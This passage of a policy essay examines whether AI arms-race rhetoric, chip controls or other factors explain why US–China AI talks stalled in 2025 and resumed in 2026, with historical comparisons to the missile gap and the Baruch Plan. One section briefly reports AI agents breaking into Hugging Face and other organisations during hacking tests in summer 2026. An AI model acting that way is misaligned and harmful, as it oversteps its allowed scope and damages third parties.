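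*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, separates races over weapons from "latent" races over chips, computing power, talent and other resources. It places the US–China competition mainly in the latent category and argues that calling it an arms race helps to bring the competition about. If so, most of the effect may lie outside the weapons budget. The thesis uses historical cases, which can illustrate how such an effect might work but can't show how much of the Pentagon's spending it accounts for.

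A more promising approach is to compare uses of AI within the Pentagon. If better commercial models are driving the budget, AI for payroll, maintenance and military hospitals should grow about as fast as AI for fighting in the Pacific. If talk about China matters, programmes that officials justify by citing China should grow faster than technically similar ones justified without reference to China. Faster growth could still be a response to China's actual forces, so the researcher would have to check whether it followed speeches or new intelligence. The 2027 budget book gives a single figure of $6.8 billion for "military and business activities", so the researcher would first have to break it down line by line.

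## Why some US–China AI talks stalled and others went ahead

Talks about AI need both governments, so American speeches could have stopped them by making Beijing unwilling to attend or Washington unwilling to propose them. Critics who blame the race narrative for failed talks mostly have Beijing's unwillingness in mind.

Talks can also fail in several ways. The governments might never meet, meet once and never again, keep meeting without agreeing on anything, or make an agreement that has no effect. Hostile speeches could plausibly prevent a meeting. They are a worse explanation for an agreement that has no effect, because friendly leaders can easily produce one if they need something to announce at the end of a summit.

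| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI risks in Geneva | No agreement and no second meeting |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi say humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No visible effect |
| 2025 | No official talks devoted to AI | |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | A trade board and a promise of "strategic stability" |
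| 19–20 Sept 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks in New York | Preparation for the summit |
| 23–25 Sept 2026 | Xi visits Washington | Agreement on an incident channel and another dialogue in November |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A spoken understanding on military AI |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Reported date of the next AI dialogue | No known announcement by early December |

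### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. American officials told reporters beforehand that their technology protection policies were not up for negotiation. In its summary of the meeting, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments called the exchange constructive. In August 2024 they discussed holding a second round, but Biden left office before one took place.

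The statement on human control of nuclear weapons came from a summit in Lima, and both governments included it in their summaries. It required little of either side, because American policy already kept humans in control of nuclear launches and the statement gave neither country a way to check what the other did. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether it had any effect.

Official AI talks stopped in 2025, although the US and Chinese governments met often that year. Their trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur between May and October, and Trump met Xi in Busan on 30 October. China's summary of the Busan meeting named AI as a promising area for cooperation. Even so, almost eleven months passed before officials held another dialogue on AI.

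That dialogue took place within the trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to a statement from China's commerce ministry carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reports. The earlier Geneva talks did not count because they had taken place through a separate channel.

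Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that the governments did not specify which incidents would count as serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

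Bessent set out more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Americans should have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

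The Shenzhen meeting produced three accounts of what the leaders had agreed about AI. In China's official version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

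Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

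Requiring human involvement might also achieve little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds could meet the requirement while exercising little judgment.

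### Whether the November round took place

The Geneva talks were not followed by a second meeting, so the September agreement did better in this respect only if one took place. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. Five days after the leaders spoke in Shenzhen, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due in November, so their conversation does not seem to have counted. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the 27th as the date.

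Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place. An ordinary reporting delay probably doesn't explain this, because officials announced similar meetings quickly. The new trade board's farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the 25th, according to World Journal's *川普喊做更多事 川習三會後 美中貿委會農業工作組首開會*. Chinese state media also reported September's AI dialogue within a day or two, for example in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

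Suppose, using invented numbers, that on 26 November the round looked 85% likely to go ahead, with an 80% chance of an announcement within a week if it did. A week of silence would lower the probability that it took place to about 53%. Officials might also have postponed it. UDN reports that the September agreement called for another round in the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting in December, when Trump and Xi expect to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami.

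Like the Geneva talks, the 2026 dialogue has had one confirmed meeting so far. Unlike Geneva, it has led to an incident channel, at least on paper. But nobody has shown that the channel works, and officials have published no result from the exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised.

### What did not change

Competition over chips cannot alone explain why the talks stopped and restarted, because the United States and China were competing over chips in 2024, when they talked about AI, in 2025, when they did not, and in September 2026, when they started again. Race rhetoric cannot alone explain it either, because it was also present throughout. For example, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme three days after the Lima statement.

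| | 2024 | 2025 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks | One meeting, one joint statement | None | One confirmed meeting, an incident channel |
| Rivalry over chips | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Race rhetoric | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Presidential support for AI talks | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| Tariff truce | No tariff war on the scale of 2025 | For parts of the year | Yes |
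| Who led the talks | Diplomats and security officials | | Economic officials |
| Major public incidents involving AI agents | None comparable | None comparable | Yes |

The weeks before the September agreement were particularly tense. The Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models and threatened sanctions, while Beijing accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook". Experts thought the summit was unlikely to change anything, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report published by KPBS the week before. Predictions based on the strength of the rivalry or the rhetoric would have been wrong.

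Critics of the race narrative can reply that "strong" is too crude a label. Biden's officials were often more guarded in public, whereas Trump's Action Plan made the race official policy in July 2025. Talks then lapsed around the time presidential race rhetoric was loudest. This is consistent with the lapse but doesn't explain why talks resumed, because Trump kept up the race rhetoric in 2026. Berkowitz reports that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters. The talks might still have resumed sooner without such rhetoric.

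The lapse poses a similar problem for realists. They can easily explain why rivals who fear an accident would talk to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They would also have to explain why that fear led to talks in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025.

The lapse may also have come from US officials' distrust of AI regulation, which has little to do with China. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed. Officials who distrust regulation have a reason to avoid talks about AI risks, and also to talk about a race, because a race is a convenient argument against regulation. Their distrust could therefore be a confounder that explains both the race rhetoric and the lapse. This explanation also fits the evidence that Beijing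 remained interested in cooperation, such as its summary of the Busan meeting.

### Leaders, the trade truce and the choice of channel

Every US–China agreement on AI since 2023 has come from a meeting between the two presidents. The California summit led to the Geneva talks, the Lima summit produced the statement on AI and nuclear weapons, and the Washington summit produced the incident channel. But Trump and Xi made no known AI agreement in Busan, so a summit does not guarantee one.

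The presidents' own wishes probably mattered. Bessent said he had set up the dialogue at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report whose other quotations match Western accounts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi at the Shenzhen summit that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. But Trump's preferences can't be the whole explanation, because he was also president in 2025. Whatever changed his mind or his calculations would be the more useful cause to identify.

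AI talks may have benefited from a general improvement in relations. At the May summit, the leaders promised a relationship of "strategic stability". Military contacts then increased. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If talks on ships, farm goods and AI all advanced together, better relations could explain much of the change without any cause specific to AI.

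The same report contains evidence that policy can change rhetoric. The official in its headline, Elbridge Colby, is one of the main writers of Trump's defence strategies, and he told a Washington audience that taking China seriously was "a mark of respect". The Korea Times says he has become more measured as Trump has turned to personal diplomacy with Xi. A researcher who found milder speeches alongside more talks could easily conclude that the speeches led to the talks, when the turn to diplomacy may have softened the speeches.

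The trade truce, which the leaders have extended to 10 January 2027, gave both governments a reason to keep relations calm. But the truce wasn't enough to produce AI talks by itself, because an earlier version began after the Busan meeting and brought none for most of a year. Good trade relations weren't strictly necessary either, since the 2024 Geneva meeting took place on the day Biden announced large tariff increases on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods.

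Adding AI to the trade negotiations may have helped the AI talks go ahead in a way that the truce alone did not. The Geneva talks had no regular schedule and nothing else to keep them going. The trade negotiators meet repeatedly, report to officials close to both leaders, and want agreements on other subjects. The agenda for the September round included tariff cuts, new trade and investment boards, and the truce itself, so adding AI took little extra effort. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks as well. Political will might also explain the choice of channel, because the leaders could have kept AI out of the trade talks if they had not wanted to discuss it.

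### Chip controls

The 2024 and 2026 talks had similar rules about chips. Washington would not negotiate over its chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and in 2026 Bessent separated military AI from competition by saying that human control had "nothing to do with" competition. Keeping chip controls off the agenda can therefore help a meeting take place, but it doesn't explain why no second meeting has yet been confirmed in either case.

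By September 2026, Trump had loosened export controls slightly by allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which might have made Beijing more willing to talk. But Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips. If Beijing did not much want the H200, permission to buy it was a small concession.

Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, but Xi met Trump as planned. If the officials' dialogue planned for 27 November did not take place, the new rules would be an obvious possible cause. But China would have had to retaliate selectively, because it hosted the American farm delegation the week after the rules came out.

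Hawkish officials do not always prevent talks. Bessent led the AI dialogue, although KJZZ describes him as more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling chips to the country. In the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, Bessent also used race rhetoric, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

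### More capable models and the incidents of summer 2026

Advances in AI could explain why governments became more interested in its dangers. Bessent argued this on 10 November, saying the need for new kinds of risk management would grow as the technology advanced. But models also improved quickly during 2025, when there were no talks. One could claim that AI passed some threshold of danger in 2026, but it would be easy to choose that threshold after seeing when the talks resumed.

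The incidents of that summer are a more specific possible explanation. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

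These events help separate the causes because they made AI itself look more dangerous while leaving the rivalry roughly as it was. They involved American companies' models and gave Washington no new reason to fear China. The timing also fits, since Bessent concentrated on the channel for reporting incidents when he met Chinese officials two months later. One would expect that kind of agreement after a summer of incidents. The Geneva talks of 2024, by contrast, had covered AI risks more generally.

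The incidents can't have caused the channel if the two governments were already close to agreeing on one before July. The Straits Times credits plans to improve communication on AI risks to the May and September summits jointly, so it doesn't show how far the plans had got by May. Governments have also used hotlines since the Cold War, so officials looking for something to announce might have proposed one even without the incidents. The incidents probably helped, and they explain the form of the agreement better than any other candidate, but they explain less well why the leaders were willing to cooperate.

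Trump's promise of joint guardrails in November may have had more to do with events at home. In September he had been reluctant to accept new safeguards. By 20 November, he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of technology outages in the United States. KJZZ mentions this as background to his announcement.

### Whether talk of a shared danger helped

Security rhetoric that presents AI as a threat to everyone, known as "macrosecuritization", should in theory make cooperation easier because it gives both governments a common danger to address.

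Little of what the negotiators said in 2026 was that dramatic. Bessent spoke of "shared risks" and preventing misunderstandings, while Xi spoke of safety risks and human control. Neither said publicly that survival was at stake or asked for exceptional measures, so a version of the coding rule adapted to shared threats would class their statements as ordinary risk management. Trump came closer to alarm when he said the technology "may be too super", but at the Shenzhen summit he had called it "almost completely good" and opposed any global regulation that would stifle it.

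A stronger version came from Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement in January 2025 had told Trump to win the "AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her demand qualifies as an exceptional measure. But Wang's essay can't have contributed to the Shenzhen meeting, because it appeared on 22 November, three days after the meeting.

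American AI companies had already tried shared-threat rhetoric in mid-September, when they called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The call "did not go over well in China", according to KPBS. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to be suspicious when the leading companies propose that everyone slow down. Warnings about a common danger may work better when they come from both governments, or when the proposed remedy does not preserve one side's lead.

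The new American name for AI might make the talks look more apocalyptic than they were. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", and named the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump later said Xi liked the term. But Xinhua described the same agreement as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", and used that term again after Shenzhen. Otherwise, both accounts described almost the same subject, including "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents.

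Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than any human, and his officials now do the same. VOA, which the American government funds, told readers that SI is "commonly known as" artificial intelligence. A researcher counting references to superintelligence in American documents from late 2026 would therefore find a huge increase, mostly because the name changed. Likewise, the dialogue's title does not mean that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about machines smarter than people.

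### Unofficial talks and Chinese mistrust

Even when official talks stop, academics, former officials and retired officers from both countries hold private meetings, which diplomats call "Track Two". These meetings can prepare official agreements. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that her colleagues used them to float ideas for restoring military contacts after China cut them off in 2022. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that years of such discussions had made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. As a participant, he may overrate their influence, but the statement's narrow, technical subject is consistent with his account.

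Unofficial talks did not keep the official ones going in 2025. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who has taken part in an unofficial dialogue on economics that includes AI, said such talks can prepare the ground but can't replace government leadership. Some participants found the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

These meetings also produced the best testimony that race language weakened Chinese supporters of safeguards. Samm Sacks of New America reported the complaint a Chinese participant made in Shanghai in 2025 about the Action Plan's first line. The effect is plausible, because someone in Beijing who argues for restraint will have a harder time if a colleague can point to an American document that promises global dominance.

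Sacks's account calls for caution because she was reporting what one person said about arguments she did not witness, and a Chinese participant speaking to Americans has some reason to blame Washington. China's government also continued to support AI governance in public. Three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. His proposal shows that the plan's language did not immediately stop Chinese officials from discussing the subject publicly. It doesn't show that they ignored the language, because the proposal must have been in preparation before the plan appeared.

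Sacks had a more encouraging experience in the summer of 2026, when she took part in AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing. She called them "very substantive" and heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" from the participants. Shanahan said that Chinese participants still saw their country as the underdog but for the first time thought AI was too important not to discuss. Americans were still talking about an AI race, so if that language had discouraged such people in 2025, other developments outweighed it a year later. However, people who attend these meetings are more open to cooperation than most officials.

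The evidence that chips mattered more is better because it comes from governments as well as individuals. China complained about American restrictions in its summary of the Geneva talks, and its ministries did so again in November 2026. Beran said AI is among the hardest subjects to discuss partly because of the fear of chokepoints and of being held back. According to KPBS, American officials tend to worry about hacking and loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials worry about political stability and making their own hardware. Softer speeches would not remove any of these concerns.

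China's official complaints probably understate how much race rhetoric matters, because governments complain about what they hope to change. China can ask Washington to lift a chip rule, but it would gain little by asking Trump to stop saying "race". Nobody has shown that this rhetoric helped to widen the chip controls of October 2022, but if it did, it also damaged the talks indirectly, by adding to mistrust over chips. On the public evidence, chip controls were a larger obstacle for Beijing than rhetoric, but neither prevented a meeting once both presidents wanted one.

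### What negotiating records would need to show

An invitation to a second round of the Geneva talks would be the most useful document for explaining why they lapsed in 2025. If Beijing sent one and Washington never answered, Chinese anger at American speeches could not have been the reason. Researchers would then look for the cause in American files, which might show that officials rejected the talks because they thought the United States had to win a race, or because the new administration considered AI safety a distraction. If Washington did invite China, researchers would look to Chinese files instead.

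A critic's case would be much stronger with a Chinese document that cited the Action Plan or a particular speech as a reason to refuse a meeting, shorten an agenda or leave safety officials out of a delegation. The document would need to predate the decision, since officials can find an offensive quotation afterwards to justify what they did. If the document also mentioned chip controls, researchers could check whether Chinese negotiators ever offered to attend in exchange for looser controls, and whether they offered anything in exchange for milder language.

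For 2026, dated drafts of the summit agendas would help most. If the incident channel first appeared in a draft written after the attack on Hugging Face, that would be evidence that the incidents led to it, while finding it in an April draft would nearly rule that out. Records of the trade talks could show whether He Lifeng accepted the AI dialogue in return for something else, such as tariff cuts. Notes from officials preparing for 27 November would show whether they met that day and, if not, which government cancelled and whether its first draft of the explanation mentioned the chip rules.

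## Comparing other rivalries and other technologies

The records that would explain the 2026 talks will probably stay closed for decades, but historians have already read many of the records of older rivalries. Comparing those rivalries with the AI race is one way to learn something sooner. Older cases also add variation, which the US–China case lacks because rivalry and race rhetoric have both been strong for most of the period since 2017.

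A researcher can look for the effect of rhetoric by comparing two cases with similar rivalry but different rhetoric, and for the effect of rivalry by comparing similar rhetoric about a hostile country and a friendly one. Political scientists call this a "most similar" design, which goes back to a method John Stuart Mill described in 1843. Cases in which rivalry and rhetoric were both strong but the results differed are also useful.

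The table sorts seven cases in this way. "Rivalry" here means general strategic rivalry, and "rhetoric" means American speech that presents the other country as a security threat on the issue in question.

| | Strong rhetoric | Weak rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong rivalry** | US–Soviet control of atomic energy, 1946; the missile gap, 1957–61; US–Soviet arms limits, 1969–72; US–China AI, since 2017 | US–China climate talks, 2014–24 |
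| **Weak rivalry** | US–Japan chips, 1985–91 | US–South Korea chips, 1992–93 |

The three Soviet cases belong in the top row because the United States and the Soviet Union had opposing alliances or were forming them, and each was preparing for a possible war with the other. China belongs there because of Taiwan and the military build-up around it. Japan and South Korea go in the bottom row because they were US allies that hosted American troops, although Japan was also a strong commercial competitor.

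The table's columns are harder to justify. *The American securitization of China and Russia* (2019) finds that since 2015 American officials have presented the two countries as an existential threat to America's position and to the liberal-democratic order. That finding covers rivalry in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and others extended the officials' argument to AI. American leaders did describe climate change as a threat to survival, but they were warning about warming, not China. The Japanese case only partly meets the coding rule for securitizing rhetoric, since American officials warned that dependence on Japan would weaken the armed forces but seldom said that the nation's survival was at stake. The table also leaves out what the other governments said. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces Beijing's own long record of such rhetoric through the Cold War, nuclear weapons and climate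 change.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. The CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from the special intelligence estimate that followed, which judged the Soviet missile programme to be an extremely high priority. Journalists and politicians soon claimed that the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the claim in the Senate in 1958 and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

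Comparing the public claims with the secret estimates helps distinguish exaggeration from honest error. The figures for 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Who, and when | Soviet ICBMs expected or estimated for 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
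| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Alsop's figure was nearly seven times the CIA's, which was itself at least six times too high. The estimate of 21 September 1961, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), called the change a "sharp downward revision". Historians usually put the true number of operational Soviet ICBMs at about four.

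Institutional interests may explain part of the error. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. British analysts working from very similar raw intelligence made more accurate estimates, apparently because they started from different assumptions. Intelligence estimates, like the Pentagon's reports on China, are therefore not a neutral measure of rivalry.

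Historians disagree about whether Kennedy knew that the missile gap was doubtful. *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, reports the view that he was willing to ignore the truth because the claim was so useful to his campaign. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed him in July 1960. But the CIA was then still predicting 150 Soviet ICBMs for the following summer, when the United States would have only a few dozen, so Kennedy could have believed Dulles and honestly warned of a gap.

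The decisions officials made once they knew there was no missile gap are more informative. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. In March the administration asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The expansion continued after the September estimate. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. President Eisenhower's last plans had included roughly half as many Minutemen and 19 submarines.

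In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, so the administration built a large force in case it did. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the administration would not have needed such a large force. The historian Desmond Ball gave more weight to bargaining in Washington. In his account, the Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, some White House advisers wanted far fewer, and the final number was one that the Air Force and Congress would tolerate. McNamara's explanation requires only uncertainty about the rival, while in Ball's, rhetoric could matter because a president who had campaigned on a missile gap would have found it hard to cut the programme.

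Eisenhower heard the same warnings but yielded to them much less. He sped up some missile programmes after 1957 but rejected most of the extra spending that his critics demanded. Rhetoric and rivalry were strong under both presidents, so the difference in their responses seems to depend on whether the president accepted the warnings or had made them himself.

The Soviet Union then did build the missiles, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. This comes close to Robert Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the original belief was false and Americans acted on it. But it is uncertain whether their actions caused the Soviet buildup, because Soviet leaders also had the humiliation of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to respond to.

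The missile gap implies that a build-up can outlast the false belief that helped to start it, so correcting a mistaken estimate of Chinese AI in 2027 might not reduce the Pentagon's plans by much. In Richardson's model of an arms race, the budget would stay high even after the estimate of *y* had fallen. However, a rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles were. By late 1961, spies, intercepted signals and satellite photographs of launchers had largely settled the argument over the missile gap, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the model inside it can do. The cases also differ because AI has a civilian market and ICBMs did not.

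### American chips and a friendly rival

If the United States took exceptional measures only against strategic rivals, it would have treated Japan's lead in semiconductors as an ordinary trade problem. In the early 1980s, Japanese companies took over most of the market for memory chips. Prices collapsed in 1985, Intel stopped making its main memory product, and in 1986 Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales.

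American companies filed a trade complaint in June 1985. On 31 July 1986, the American and Japanese governments reached an agreement under which Japan would stop its companies from selling chips below cost. In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government acknowledged an American expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise from under 10% to slightly more than 20% within five years. President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987, after deciding that Japan was not keeping its promises.

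The Pentagon became involved mostly afterwards. In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu proposed to buy control of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley chipmaker. The secretaries of commerce and defence objected, partly on security grounds, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, which was French-controlled, so they can't have been objecting to foreign ownership alone. In February 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board had warned that American weapons depended on advanced electronics, which in turn depended on chips, and that the country was losing its lead in making chips. Fourteen American companies then set up Sematech, a research consortium to which the Pentagon contributed $100 million a year. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

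The sequence suggests that the security argument mattered more for Sematech than for the trade agreement. Companies had won the agreement before the task force reported, mainly by complaining about unfair prices. But officials who disliked industrial subsidies could accept a subsidy for Sematech because it was for defence.

Scholars and participants still disagree about how much of this came from a real threat. Clyde Prestowitz, who negotiated for the Reagan administration, argued that Japan's government had targeted an industry that America needed to keep. The economist Douglas Irwin emphasised how effectively the chipmakers had organised and lobbied during a slump. If Irwin is right, the companies' interests produced both the alarm and the measures, as in the causal graph for AI.

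By 1993 South Korea's Samsung was the largest maker of memory chips in the world, and the American chipmaker Micron complained about Korean prices as it had about Japanese ones. Washington imposed duties, but Samsung's were below 1%. It did not demand a share of the Korean market or set up another Sematech, and few people in Washington called Korean chips a danger to national security. This fits the claim that rhetoric made a difference. But by then most American companies had left the memory business, so there was less to protect, and computer makers were glad to have an alternative to Japanese suppliers.

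The Japanese case implies that military rivalry is not necessary for some of the measures people now attribute to the AI race, such as government money for chip research and a veto over foreign purchases. It gives much less support to the claim that rhetoric can produce the other measures, because Washington did not try to keep all of Japan from buying advanced computers or start an arms race with Tokyo. The talks also succeeded, at least on paper. Japan depended on American troops for its defence and on American customers for its exports, so it had strong reasons, which Beijing lacks, to make concessions.

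### The Baruch Plan and the agreements of 1972

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", words that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, inspect every country and punish violations. No government could use its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

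Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

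Scholars explain the failure in several ways. In the literature that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Revisionist Cold War historians have made a similar complaint about Baruch, who had toughened an earlier, more generous draft. The historian David Holloway doubted that better terms would have helped, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so the speech did not start the Soviet programme, though a different offer might conceivably have slowed it.

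*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall's summary of his own article, adds that people disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but President Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, governments had built their defences around the bomb, and giving it up would have required large sacrifices.

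On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors per site. The other agreement froze the number of intercontinental ballistic missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands more warheads.

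The rivalry continued. Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using, less than three weeks before he signed. Threat rhetoric had also been strong, at least when the talks began in 1969. That March, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress there was "no question" that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Nixon's language softened as the summit approached, so a strict coder might move 1972 towards the middle of the table. Even so, years of alarming speeches had not prevented an agreement.

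Other conditions had changed much more since 1946. Only the United States had the bomb then, but by 1972 each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Each could also count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The 1972 agreements also required far less, since they left thousands of nuclear weapons under national control. The political scientist Emanuel Adler credited a community of American experts, whose ideas about stability spread to Soviet scientists and officials, partly through unofficial meetings. Realists would reply that Soviet leaders listened because they had reached rough equality with the United States and had something to gain from keeping it.

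For AI, these two cases imply that strong rivalry and alarming speeches don't rule out an agreement if both sides fear the same outcome, neither expects to win, and each can check what the other does. The Baruch Plan also suggests that a rival may reject a proposal that preserves the proposer's lead, such as the call by American AI companies in September 2026 for a global slowdown. The comparison with 1972 fails on verification, both for the same reason as the missile gap comparison and because a model is much easier to copy than a missile.

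Sharing safety methods would be difficult for a related reason. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them could reveal secrets. The exchange of model-testing methods that Scott Bessent expects from the AI dialogue could have the same problem, since a good test of a model's dangerous abilities may reveal what those abilities are.

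### Climate talks between the same two states

The climate case comes closest to holding the rivalry constant, because it involves the same two governments in the same years. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement helped make the 2015 Paris Agreement possible. The two governments also issued joint climate statements in 2021 and 2023, when American talk of an AI race with China was common.

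Speakers treated climate change as a matter of survival. *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, published by E-International Relations, quotes UN secretary-general António Guterres's phrase "collective suicide pact". But the danger he described threatened everyone, and cooperation went further on climate than on AI, as critics of the race narrative would expect.

General rivalry still interrupted climate talks between the US and China. Beijing suspended them, along with talks on several military matters, on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The suspension did not require anyone to call climate policy a security threat. A year earlier, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had warned the American climate envoy that cooperation on climate could not remain an oasis for long if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

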